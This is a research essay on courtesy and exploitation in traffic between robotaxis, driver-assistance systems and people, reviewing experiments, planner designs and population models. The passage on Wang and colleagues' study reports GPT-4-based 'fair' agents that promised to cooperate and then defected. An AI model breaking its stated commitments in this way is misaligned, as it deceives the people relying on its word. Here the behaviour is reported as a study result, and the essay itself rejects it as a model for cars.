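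On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. The last three came after a software update on 6 November that Waymo had intended to reduce the problem, as Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, points out. (Accounts differ on whether the Burlingame incident was on 5 or 9 November, so it may or may not be the one that followed the update.)

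The other recall concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software fix for this problem by 6 November. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes, and its driverless cars remained off the freeways. Before the cars can return to freeways in California, Waymo must show the DMV that they can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

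None of this is evidence that Waymo's cars exploit courtesy. Construction workers do not step aside for a car in a closed lane out of courtesy, and a car that fails to recognise the closure is not relying on them to do so. The restriction shows that software can be safe in ordinary traffic and still handle unusual situations badly. More caution around cones and patrol cars would address that problem but would not determine how the cars should behave at a busy merge.

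### How to measure who gives way to whom

The most useful evidence would compare how often a robotaxi gives way with how often people give way to it. At each junction or merge, an observer could record who had priority, who went first and how much the other side slowed down. Two rates then matter:

- *g* is the share of encounters in which the robotaxi gave way, among those where it had priority.
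- *t* is the share in which the other driver gave way, among those where the other driver had priority.

The difference, *g* − *t*, could be called the vehicle's yield balance. It averages zero among human drivers, because each encounter has one driver with priority and one without, and one driver receives any courtesy the other gives. A robotaxi with a negative balance receives courtesy at a higher rate than it gives it.

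The figures below are invented to show how the measure works.

| Driver | Gives way when it has priority (*g*) | Others give way to it when they have priority (*t*) | Yield balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with each other | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| Deferential software | 40% | 5% | +35 points |
| Assertive software | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| Possibly exploitative software | 3% | 25% | −22 points |

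Moving from deferential to assertive software would reduce the balance by 35 points. Residents would notice a much ruder car, even though it would still be as courteous as the average driver. This may have happened in San Francisco, but the incidents reported there don't show whether the cars became less courteous than that.

A negative balance could also arise without exploitation, because people may let a robotaxi go first out of wariness, as some of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees described doing. The timing of the braking would help to separate these cases. A driver who slows before the robotaxi moves has offered it the gap, whereas one who brakes hard after it pulls out probably had no choice. Waymo could also replay the encounter in simulation to check whether its software had relied on the driver to brake.

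The comparison also needs to separate software versions. The public recordings behind the cut-in comparison cannot be used for this because they probably predate the change Ludwick described. Waymo could install an update first on a randomly chosen half of its cars in a city. Both versions would then meet the same drivers at the same junctions in the same weeks, and human drivers recorded there would provide the baseline. Repeating the count some months later would show whether people had started to respond differently.

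Such a study would need little data for a large fleet. If an update raised *t* from 10% to 12%, an 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 3,800 encounters with each version, or fewer than two per car in Waymo's fleet. The true number would be somewhat higher, because encounters at the same junction tend to be similar. Outside researchers could film junctions to count who gives way, but without Waymo's help they would not know which version each car was running and could not replay its decisions.

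## Does driving assistance weaken courtesy between people?

Automation may also change how people treat each other. Many cars now have driver assistance that brakes or steers to prevent a collision. A driver who relies on it has less need to work out with an oncoming driver who should give way. Courtesy between people could then fade even if nobody exploits anyone else's cooperation.

### Robot cars on a single-lane road

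*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports an experiment on this question in which 300 people in the United States drove miniature robot cars, about 6.5 centimetres long, over the internet. Two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road in a model landscape, and each driver watched through a camera on their own car. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but the car then lost 75% of its speed. Each round paid up to $1.50, minus five cents for every second that passed, and a collision paid nothing. Each pair played ten rounds.

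The main experiment had 120 pairs and four kinds of car:

- With manual driving, the car only warned of an obstacle ahead.
- With automatic braking, it also stopped once, and the driver then had to decide what to do.
- With automatic steering, it swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver had not.
- With both systems, it stopped once and, if the driver kept going, slowed down sharply and swerved.

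Both drivers in a pair had the same kind of car and knew it. Half of the pairs could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which appeared only when the sender's car was in the other driver's view.

### How automatic steering changes the game

With manual driving, the two drivers play chicken. Let *b* be what a driver earns by staying on the road all the way, and *c* what a driver loses by choosing to swerve. Automatic steering replaces the crash payoff of zero with *b* − *c*∗, where *c*∗ is the loss from the automatic swerve.

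| Your choice | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual driving | 0 | *b* |
| Go straight, automatic steering | *b* − *c*∗ | *b* |
| Swerve | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. A manual driver earns 6 by swerving. Going straight earns 10 if the other driver swerves and nothing otherwise, so the two choices break even when the other driver has a 0.6 probability of swerving. If an automatic swerve reduces the payoff by only 3 (*c*∗ = 3), going straight earns either 10 or 7, both more than 6, so the driver no longer has to think about what the other person will do. The same holds whenever *c*∗ is smaller than *c*, and if the two are equal, going straight is still never worse.

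Shirado and colleagues say that this turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, which is only partly right. Two drivers who both swerve earn 6 each, less than the 7 each would earn if both went straight. The dilemma appears only when they can take turns, because a driver who alternates between going straight and giving way earns 10 and then 6, an average of 8. In general, taking turns earns an average of *b* − *c*/2 per round, so it beats automatic steering only if *c*∗ is more than half of *c*. If the automatic swerve cost just 1, both drivers could go straight every time and earn 9 each, so they would lose no money by giving up on courtesy.

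### What the drivers did

Without messages, drivers took turns giving way in 34.6% of rounds with manual driving. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6%, and automatic steering cut it to 4.7%. The researchers counted a round as turn-taking if it belonged to a sequence in which the two drivers alternated in giving way.

| Assistance | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages | Drivers who sent a message, per round |
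|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

Automatic braking and steering had opposite effects partly because of speed. A concession helps the other driver only if they notice it in time to stay on the road. Automatic braking slowed the cars and gave people that time. With automatic steering, people drove faster, so even when one driver swerved early, it was often too late for the other to benefit. Messages mattered later, when the driver who had gained from a concession decided whether to return it. Drivers with automatic steering seldom sent messages, and the cars had often passed each other before a message could arrive.

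The drivers who relied on automatic steering were not exploiting each other under the four-part test, because they were counting on the car rather than on the other person's cooperation. Usually both cars swerved, so the drivers no longer needed courtesy and stopped showing it.

The researchers also scored how much each driver's behaviour benefited the other driver. Purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% of cases with manual driving to 79.3% with automatic steering. However, drivers who let the car swerve received no credit for helping the other driver. Without messages, drivers left the swerve to the car 88.3% of the time and scored as purely self-interested 88.0% of the time. With messages, the figures were 71.0% and 70.7%. The score therefore seems mostly to measure how often people used automatic steering, rather than a separate change in their attitude to others.

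Automatic steering also raised people's earnings. It reduced collisions, which occurred in 10.7% of rounds when people drove manually and could not send messages. Among pairs who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering averaged 65.4 cents a round and manual drivers 55.8 cents. Drivers with automatic steering also earned more than the drivers in other groups who succeeded in taking turns. The automatic swerve may have cost so little that there was hardly a dilemma left, but people who took turns probably also lost time by slowing down to coordinate.

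Shirado and colleagues describe the difference in earnings as a 14.7% surcharge that manual drivers paid for the chance to take turns. But those drivers did not choose manual driving, so the figure does not show that anyone would pay for that chance. People were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of how much they themselves had earned, which is some evidence that they valued courtesy for its own sake.

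### Do changed payoffs explain the whole effect?

The cars with both systems help to answer this, because the researchers made their automatic swerve cost more than a voluntary one. Giving way was again the better choice against a driver who refused to yield, and taking turns earned the most. Without messages, people gave way about as often as with automatic braking alone. But even when they could send messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% under manual driving.

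The researchers conclude that assistance changes the payoffs and also stops people from seeing the encounter as a shared problem. A simpler explanation is that drivers still lose less by failing to coordinate than they would with manual driving. In the example above, if the automatic swerve reduced each driver's payoff by 6, two drivers who both went straight would earn 4 each instead of nothing, so they would still have a reason to take turns, but a weaker one than manual drivers have.

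In a further experiment, 30 pairs played five rounds with automatic steering and five without, with messaging available to all. When automatic steering was switched on halfway through, drivers quickly stopped giving way. When it was switched off halfway through, they did not give way significantly more often, and their speed and use of messages did not change either. Shirado and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect on the norm itself.

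That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 15 pairs lost their automatic steering, and they then had just five rounds to build a new habit. The study compared them with what they would have done if the steering had stayed on. A comparison with new pairs in their first five rounds of manual driving would be more informative, since any two people need some time to start taking turns. If the pairs that lost automatic steering took longer to do so than the new pairs, the assistance itself would have done some harm.

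### Physical and virtual cars

People might behave less considerately in a game because they know it is one. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared the robot cars with virtual cars in a matching digital landscape. The study had 240 participants in 120 pairs, with 15 pairs for each combination of real or virtual cars, manual driving or automatic steering, and messages or no messages. The controls and pay were the same in both settings, and all participants had to show they knew which kind of car they were driving.

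| Manual driving | Collisions | Took turns |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual cars, no messages | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Virtual cars, with messages | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Robot cars, no messages | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Robot cars, with messages | 10.7% | 24.7% |

People collided less often when they knew the cars were physical robots, even though the robots were toys and a collision carried the same penalty as in the virtual version. Messages raised turn-taking by 20 percentage points with the robot cars but by only two points with the virtual ones. Without messages, though, people took turns less often with the robot cars than with the virtual ones, apparently because they waited longer before swerving.

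With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any of the four combinations. The researchers conclude that assistance overrides the benefits of realism. This fits the data, although realism cannot affect turn-taking that never starts. The drivers' comments suggest that the two groups saw the task differently. One driver with automatic steering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while a manual driver wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

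The figures for the robot cars are almost the same as those from 2023, and the paper does not make clear whether the robot-car sessions were new. It is therefore safer to treat the virtual sessions as an extension of the 2023 result than to count the whole experiment as an independent replication.

### Programming a car in advance

Handing decisions to a machine does not always make people less considerate. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle in advance than when they made the same decisions while driving. The computerised experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch said the team had expected the opposite, because earlier research suggested that acting through a human representative might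 make people more selfish.

The dilemma was about comfort rather than right of way. Running the air conditioning made a person's journey more pleasant but harmed the environment. The researchers' explanation is that someone sitting in a hot car notices the immediate discomfort, while someone writing instructions beforehand thinks more about the wider consequences. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that the difference persisted when people could change their minds at any time and did not depend on whether others cooperated or competed. It also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma with no vehicles.

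Other experiments have found similar effects outside driving. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reported four studies in which people bargained more fairly through an agent than directly. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and they succeeded more often when agents played on everyone's behalf. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants also wrongly expected the agents to contribute less.

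How people give instructions can reverse the effect, at least for cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people more for reporting higher die rolls, which only they could see. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75% asked for honest reports. That share fell to about 50% when they chose examples to train the machine. It fell to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them benefit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

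Choosing an "Assertive" profile is more like setting that dial than writing rules, because the driver may want a faster trip without ever deciding that the car should push in front of people. Lying about a die roll differs from discourtesy in traffic, which can force others to brake, so the dice results are only a reason to run the same kind of test on driving profiles.

### Why the two could pull in opposite directions

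Automatic steering and advance programming both hand part of the driving to a machine, but they affect the person's decision differently. Automatic steering removes most of the penalty for refusing to give way. During the encounter, the person still chooses how fast to approach and whether to swerve, while the bonus shrinks. Advance programming does not change the payoffs, but the person decides before the encounter, at a calmer moment.

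Someone who programs a car not to give way is also choosing what it will do every time, while a driver can think of a refusal as a single exception. Programming may therefore make it harder to ignore how refusing affects other people, though the experiments did not isolate this explanation.

None of these experiments combined programming in advance with automatic steering. Researchers could ask people to program the robot cars before the first round and make automatic steering available to only some programmers. If changed payoffs explain the loss of courtesy, programmers with automatic steering should also tell their cars to go straight. If people mainly give in to immediate temptation, programmers should give way more often than drivers with the same equipment.

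Programming a vehicle in advance may make volunteers more considerate, but robotaxi passengers do not program the vehicle they ride in. De Melo points out that governments, manufacturers and the people who control the machines will probably share such decisions, and that their interests compete. A company that wants shorter trips faces a different choice from a volunteer deciding about air conditioning.

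### How people treat a partner who delegates

People who give considerate instructions may also receive less consideration in return. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) reported the experiment that Petrova described, in which ChatGPT sometimes made a player's decisions while the player kept the earnings. The full study involved 3,552 people, 2,905 of whom played the games.

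| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |

Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when the AI was deciding. Distrust and indifference may both have affected their behavior, unlike in the American experiments by Karpus and colleagues, where people expected about the same from AI partners as from human ones. Yet Petrova notes that ChatGPT mostly made generous choices, so much of the distrust was misplaced. Adapting the AI to the absent player's preferences did not help.

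When delegation was possible but hidden, people behaved much as they did towards a human partner. Players delegated 41% of their decisions when this was hidden and 38% when their partner would know. The games were one-off encounters between strangers, so they resemble traffic more than a ten-round game does. Unlike drivers, though, players could not see a partner's car slow down before choosing.

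Reminding people that a machine acts on someone's behalf may reduce the penalty. In an experiment with 1,198 people, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that participants reciprocated more with a machine when they knew a person would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. A visible passenger might have a similar effect on other drivers.

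### From toy cars to traffic

The experiments with robot cars show that assistance can remove courtesy between two people, but they don't show how much real assistance has removed. The most obvious difference from real driving is that a collision in the game cost a driver at most $1.50, and the next round went ahead as usual. On a road, few people would drive straight at an oncoming car and rely on automatic steering to avoid a crash. The automatic steering in the game also prevented every head-on collision, and Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on a system that makes mistakes.

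Drivers also rarely get to take turns with the same person in traffic. The researchers think their set-up fits a quiet neighbourhood better than a busy highway, where people mostly meet strangers and can only pass a favour on to someone else. The share of rounds in which one driver gave way is therefore a better guide to ordinary roads than the share in which they took turns. It is also more reliable, because with 15 pairs in each group, the 24.7% turn-taking rate represents 37 rounds, and as few as four pairs could have produced them all.

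Finally, both drivers in the game always had the same equipment, while real traffic mixes cars with and without assistance. Suppose only one car swerves automatically to avoid a crash, and both drivers know which. The driver without assistance can go straight every time and earn 10, because the other car will always swerve, and the driver with assistance earns 7. These payoffs suggest that assistance would not only make courtesy unnecessary but also leave its owner as open to exploitation as a cautious automated vehicle.

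## How should an agent behave so that it neither exploits nor is exploited?

Driving software that is designed to minimize only its own travel time needs an added incentive to yield, while software that always yields needs a way to deter people from taking advantage of it. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, even though fixing one can make the other worse.

### Counting the delay a car causes

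In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues add a courtesy term to the total cost that a car's planner tries to minimise. For each possible plan, the planner predicts the other driver's best response and what that response costs them. It then compares this with the lowest cost the driver could have had if the car had behaved in some alternative way:

total cost = own cost + λ × (other driver's cost − their cost under the alternative)

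The courtesy weight, λ, sets how much a cost to the other driver counts relative to the car's own. If the difference in brackets is negative, the planner treats it as zero, so the car gets no reward for leaving the other driver better off than the alternative would have. Sun and colleagues justify this by noting that people mind losses more than they value gains. Counting the other driver's whole cost, rather than the difference, would penalise the car for inconvenience it had not caused and could make it too timid.

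In the merge where 95% of drivers brake, pushing in gains a car 2.8 seconds on average. Suppose each driver who brakes loses 6 seconds, and that the alternative is for the car to wait, which costs the driver nothing. Pushing in then costs other drivers an average of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 seconds, so it stops paying when:

λ > 2.8/5.7 ≈ 0.49

A car that values another driver's time at half its own would therefore just about wait.

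A car that can pick out cautious drivers needs a larger weight λ. When it pushes in front of a driver who brakes 99% of the time, the car gains 3.76 seconds and the driver loses 5.94, so λ must exceed 0.63 to prevent it. If the driver always brakes, the threshold rises to about 0.67. A weight of 0.5, chosen for the average driver, would still let the car push in front of the most cautious ones.

The threshold also depends on how many people the car counts. If three drivers further back also lose 6 seconds each, the average combined delay to others is 22.8 seconds, and a car that counts all of them needs a λ of only 0.12. Sun and colleagues studied courtesy towards one driver at a time and acknowledge that being courteous to everyone is harder.

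In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a higher courtesy weight, λ, made the car leave a larger gap when it merged, so the human driver braked less. When turning left, the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction until the oncoming driver had passed. In one scene with a very high λ, the car had to use the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction. It first backed up to block the car behind it, so that the oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues concede that this behaviour may not be practical on real roads.

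### Compared with what?

The courtesy term depends on the alternative the designers choose. Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives: the car is absent, it does everything possible to help the driver, or it carries on as before.

In one simulation, a person wants to turn right into the path of a car coming from the left. If courtesy is judged against a car that is absent or fully helpful, the courteous car slows down to let the person turn, because they could otherwise have turned at once. If it is judged against a car that keeps its speed, the courteous car goes first, because the person would have had to wait anyway.

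Choosing the alternative therefore means deciding what the other driver is entitled to, which is the baseline problem in the third condition of the four-part test. Comparing with a car that keeps its speed suits roads with clear priority, but it treats a car already racing towards a gap as entitled to continue. It also doesn't require generosity, since a car that drives steadily past every side road would incur no courtesy cost, even if it regularly accepted gaps from other people. Comparing with a fully helpful car would correct this, but might make the automated car stop for everyone. None of the three alternatives refers to legal priority, and one that did would match the test more closely.

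### Social value orientation

Psychologists have a related measure called social value orientation, which expresses how much a person cares about others' outcomes as an angle, φ. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the usual formula:

total value = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × other's outcome

At 0°, people care only about themselves, at 45° they weigh both sides equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person.

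In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) used software to estimate this angle for nearby drivers during motorway merges and left turns across oncoming traffic. Including the estimates reduced the software's prediction error by 25%.

The courtesy weight λ is the tangent of the angle φ. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) multiplies the car's own cost by cos φ and a courtesy term by sin φ, and dividing both by cos φ leaves a weight of tan φ on courtesy. The paper limits φ to between 0° and 45°. The threshold of 0.49 in the merge corresponds to about 26°, the safer value of 0.67 to about 34°, and equal weighting to 45°.

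The main difference is that the usual formula counts everything that happens to the other person, whereas the courtesy term counts only how much worse off the car makes them. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out another difficulty. Some benefits, such as avoiding a crash, are shared by both drivers and so don't belong neatly to either one.

Estimating other people's orientation could also help a car exploit them. A driver who cares about others is more likely to brake, so a car with an angle of 0° would learn to push in front of such drivers. A car's own courtesy weight therefore matters more as the car gets better at recognising considerate drivers.

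### How large should the weight be?

Designers could copy the weight from people. Sun and colleagues used 153 lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted two models to 100 of them, one with a courtesy term and one without, and tested both on the other 53. The model with the courtesy term matched the real paths more closely. This suggests that drivers avoid inconveniencing the person behind, though they may leave room to avoid being hit rather than out of kindness. The fitted λ was about 98,900, but it cannot be compared with 0.49 because the model's terms are not measured in seconds.

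Sun and colleagues warn that we may not want cars to drive the way people do. They suggest that designers could set the weight higher than people do, particularly when the car is empty.

A λ of 1 is easy to justify because it counts everyone's time equally. The car then pushes in only if it saves more time than others lose. At a λ of 2, it would give up 10 seconds to spare someone 6, which wastes time overall unless the car is empty and in no hurry. But even at 1, the car would delay another driver by 3 seconds to save itself 4, which could still be exploitation if that driver had priority. A courtesy weight therefore seems better as an addition to firm priority rules than as a replacement.

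*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) also reports that, in simulation, traffic as a whole does best when vehicles are neither purely selfish nor purely altruistic. In *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, courteous vehicles could benefit themselves too, particularly in heavy traffic. For two of the five courtesy strategies it tested, giving every vehicle the same level of courtesy worked better than varying the level around the same average. This supports a common standard, although each company would still be tempted to make its vehicles slightly less courteous than its competitors'.

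### Making exploitation unprofitable

A courtesy weight does not protect the car, and can make it easier to exploit. In one of Sun and colleagues' lane-change simulations, the courteous car merged in front of the human driver. In another, where both cars started slightly faster, it dropped back and merged behind. A driver who noticed this could speed up whenever a courteous car was about to change lanes.

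In the chicken game, a person who pushes past a car that is certain to yield earns 100 points, and a person who yields earns 70. A certain cost of more than 30 points would therefore make pushing unprofitable. In practice, a vehicle will miss some people who push and penalise some who did nothing wrong. If it imposes a cost *c* on a share *r* of those who push and a share *f* of those who yield, deterrence requires:

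100 − *rc* < 70 − *fc*, or *c* > 30/(*r* − *f*)

The penalty has to exceed 37.5 points when *r* is 90% and *f* is 10%, and 75 points when *r* is 60% and *f* is 20%. Software that is bad at recognising exploitation therefore has to impose harsher penalties, and it imposes them on more innocent people.

The sequential chicken model of Fox and colleagues relies instead on a small risk of collision. If pedestrians know that the car will always slow down at the last step, nothing it does earlier will make them stop. With a crash scored at −1,000 points, the chance that the car does not slow down at that step has to be about 2.9%. The car would then hit roughly one in 35 of the pedestrians who kept going to the last step, which no company could defend.

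A small but certain penalty can deter people as well as the risk of a crash. Soni and Fox suggest that a car could come uncomfortably close to a pedestrian, drawing on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from each other. People dislike having their personal space invaded even when nobody touches them. If a pedestrian minds that discomfort more than losing 30 points, the car never needs to risk a crash. But stopping closer leaves less room for error, and a frightened person may stumble or run, so this could be reasonable only at very low speeds, if at all.

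Delaying drivers who push in is a safer way for an automated car to deter them than frightening them. If pushing in saves a driver four seconds, a resulting delay of more than four seconds removes the advantage. The car could yield but open the gap slowly, so that the other driver gets through no sooner than by waiting. At a junction, it could edge forward when its turn comes, as Google's cars did, which makes going out of turn less convenient. It could also sound its horn, which causes the other driver some embarrassment but no delay. However, delaying a driver also holds up anyone queuing behind.

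### A car that retaliates

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested delay and the horn together in an online game. Each participant drove a car towards a one-lane bridge while a virtual self-driving car approached from the other side. Whichever car started closer had priority. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took.

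For 18 participants, the car always backed off if they took the bridge out of turn. For the other 37, it backed off but honked, and in the next round it retaliated by taking the bridge first and driving slowly enough to hold the person up for 18 seconds, honking throughout. If the person behaved well in that round, the car went back to following the priority rules.

To calculate how the car should retaliate, the researchers searched for the strategy that earns it the most while keeping the other player's earnings below a limit of two cents, assuming that the other player responds as well as possible. Without that limit, the same calculation produces a car that takes the bridge first every time, whoever has priority. A method meant to protect the car from exploitation can therefore make it exploit others if the designers leave out the condition that triggers retaliation.

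In both groups, most people took the bridge out of turn at least once. Of those who did, 14 of the 31 who faced the retaliating car never did it again, while all 16 who faced the cautious car repeated it. One of these 16 said they had done what suited them best because the car was "completely submissive". In the group with the cautious car, 32% described their own driving as fair, compared with 73% in the group with the retaliating car.

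This is direct evidence that a modest penalty can reduce exploitation, but more than half of those who experienced it still reoffended at least once. The retaliation may also have been harsher than necessary. In the simplified game the researchers used for their calculations, going first seems to have been worth about two cents, or four seconds, while the retaliation cost people at least eight cents. The researchers tested only one level of severity and did not separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay, though participants' comments mostly mentioned the delay.

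The biggest difference from traffic is that participants met the same car again in the next round. A driver who pushes past a robotaxi will probably never meet that vehicle again, so any penalty has to come during the same encounter or from another car in the fleet. Retaliating delays the car, which gains nothing if it never meets the driver again. The company might still benefit, because the driver may treat its other cars better. This gives a fleet operator a reason to retaliate that an individual driver lacks, and perhaps a reason to overdo it, since some of the delay would fall on the people stuck behind.

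### Vehicles that respond to other drivers

A car can cooperate conditionally without punishing anyone, by adjusting to what the other driver is doing at that moment. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, compared three kinds of car in virtual reality. Fifty licensed drivers from New York each went through 12 encounters at junctions where both roads had yield signs. One car used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to go. Another never yielded. The third was meant always to yield, and crept up to the junction at a slow, constant speed before crossing.

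After each encounter, participants rated their experience on five-point scales. They rated the responsive car about half a point less stressful than the yielding car and about 0.8 points less stressful than the car that never yielded. They also felt more relaxed with it than with either of the others. They hesitated most with the yielding car. Several could not tell whether it was going to stop, and one called it "pushy aggressive". It reminded another of meeting Waymos in San Francisco, where both cars sometimes waited for up to 30 seconds.

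These results suggest that a car can be deferential without being considerate, because yielding unclearly leaves the other driver to work out what to do. However, the yielding car was not a very good example of courtesy, since it never plainly stopped to let anyone go. A car that braked early and visibly might have done better.

The study does not show whether responsive cars are harder to exploit. Its responsive car imitated how people usually behave at junctions, rather than repaying good or bad treatment. The researchers recorded how participants drove but reported only how participants said they felt.

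### Why fair agents did better than generous ones

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, only the fair language-model agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. The 1,152 participants, who were students in China, each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. Before each round, both players sent two messages. If both cooperated, each earned 70 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10.

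The agents all ran on GPT-4 and differed only in a short description of their character. The cooperative agent tried to maximise both players' earnings, and the selfish agent tried to maximise only its own. The fair agent put itself first but also gave weight to fairness. People cooperated less with the selfish agents than with human partners, by about one standard deviation, and less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation. The difference for fair agents was about a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant.

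The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. Experts who read the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents broke their promises mainly to avoid risk or ending up with less than their partner. Wang and colleagues argue that people respect a partner who is willing to cooperate but ready to stop. Participants who met cooperative agents, by contrast, were divided over whether other people would return the agents' kindness or take advantage of it.

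That explanation is plausible but not proven. The three kinds of agent also wrote different messages, and the researchers did not vary promise-breaking on its own. Defecting remained profitable against fair agents, since it always earned more in a single round and nobody met the same partner twice. People's idea of normal behaviour seems to have changed instead. Those who played fair agents expected the most cooperation from other participants, and this expectation was the best predictor of whether they cooperated themselves. Participants saw the result of every round, so they could learn how "intelligent machines" in general behaved, much as drivers can learn about a whole fleet.

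A car must not copy the broken promises, because it could kill someone if it signals that it will wait and then goes. A safer equivalent would be a car that is slow to offer its turn to someone pushing in, but always keeps an offer once it has made it.

### What works in a whole population

Researchers use population models to study whether a few well-behaved machines could change how everyone else behaves. In these models, people occasionally compare their earnings with someone else's and may copy that person's strategy. Successful strategies spread fast if earnings strongly influence that choice, but if people mostly ignore earnings, they copy almost at random and behaviour changes slowly.

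Zimmaro and colleagues (2024) used a model to compare AI agents that help everyone with agents that help only people who cooperate. Helping everyone produced more cooperation in slow-changing societies, while helping only cooperators produced more in fast-changing ones.

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the offer is refused, neither gets anything. The model has 100 people who make offers of either 50% or 10%, and another 100 who either accept anything or refuse the low offer. The researchers added three kinds of AI agent:

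| AI agent | When people pay little attention to earnings | When people pay very close attention to earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes a fair offer | One agent makes the people making offers fair, but not all of those receiving them | No effect |
| Always refuses an unfair offer | One agent is enough for full fairness | About 58 agents are enough |
| Makes a fair offer only to those who would refuse less | Moves people towards fairness | About 8 agents are enough |

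Refusing unfair offers works because it reduces what they earn on average. Someone who offers 50% keeps 0.5 of the money. Someone who offers 10% keeps 0.9, but only if the other player accepts. If a share *s* of players refuse low offers, offering 10% earns 0.9(1 − *s*) on average, so offering half earns more once *s* exceeds about 44%. Agents that make generous offers to everyone do not affect this calculation, because the people making offers never receive offers themselves. These agents also give receivers no reason to be strict, since everyone gets the same offer. Selective agents do give them a reason, because they offer half only to strict receivers.

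In both models, selective agents do best when people are strongly inclined to copy whatever behavior earns more, because agents that are generous to everyone then reward those who give nothing back. When people copy almost at random, earnings matter less, and a generous agent can serve as an example.

The two studies reach different conclusions about slow-changing societies partly because they compare different agent behaviours. Zimmaro and colleagues compared two ways of helping. Song and colleagues also included agents that refuse unfair treatment, and found that a single one did more than a single generous agent, even when behaviour changed slowly.

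Selective agents have weaknesses too. Song and colleagues assume that these agents always know what the other player would accept, which no car does. Across a wide range of payoffs and numbers of agents, fairness also took over almost completely in only about half of the cases with selective agents, compared with about 88% of the cases with combinations of the two simpler kinds.

Neither model shows which kind of society traffic resembles. Drivers rarely find out how much time others save by pushing in, so habits may change slowly. But a popular video can spread a trick quickly. The models also assume that people copy machines as readily as they copy each other. Refusing an unfair offer in the game costs both players some money, but refusing to let someone push in could cause a crash.

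### Learning norms from people

Designers could try to extract the norms people already follow instead of choosing a strategy in advance. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in a computer game in which 96 people took turns controlling a pedestrian and a car whose paths crossed. Each player started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. The first to cross gained 50. If they collided, both lost all their points, plus a penalty of 100 for the car and 150 for the pedestrian.

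By comparing smooth encounters with failed ones, the researchers identified three principles:

- **Predictability.** It becomes clear early on who will go first.
- **Complementary values.** One player gives priority to their own progress and the other to their partner's, so their social value orientations add up to about 90°. A total well below 90° means that both are racing, and one well above it means that both are holding back.
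- **Awareness of advantage.** The player who is closer or faster usually goes first.

They wrote these principles into the instructions for five language models. Language models are too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another 24 people then played against these networks without being told they were playing machines.

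The network that followed the three principles did best. Together, it and its human partners scored nearly four times as much as pairs whose network had only a neutral description of the game, and 43% more than two people playing each other. Its human partners averaged 68 points, more than people did with any other network, so it did not succeed at their expense.

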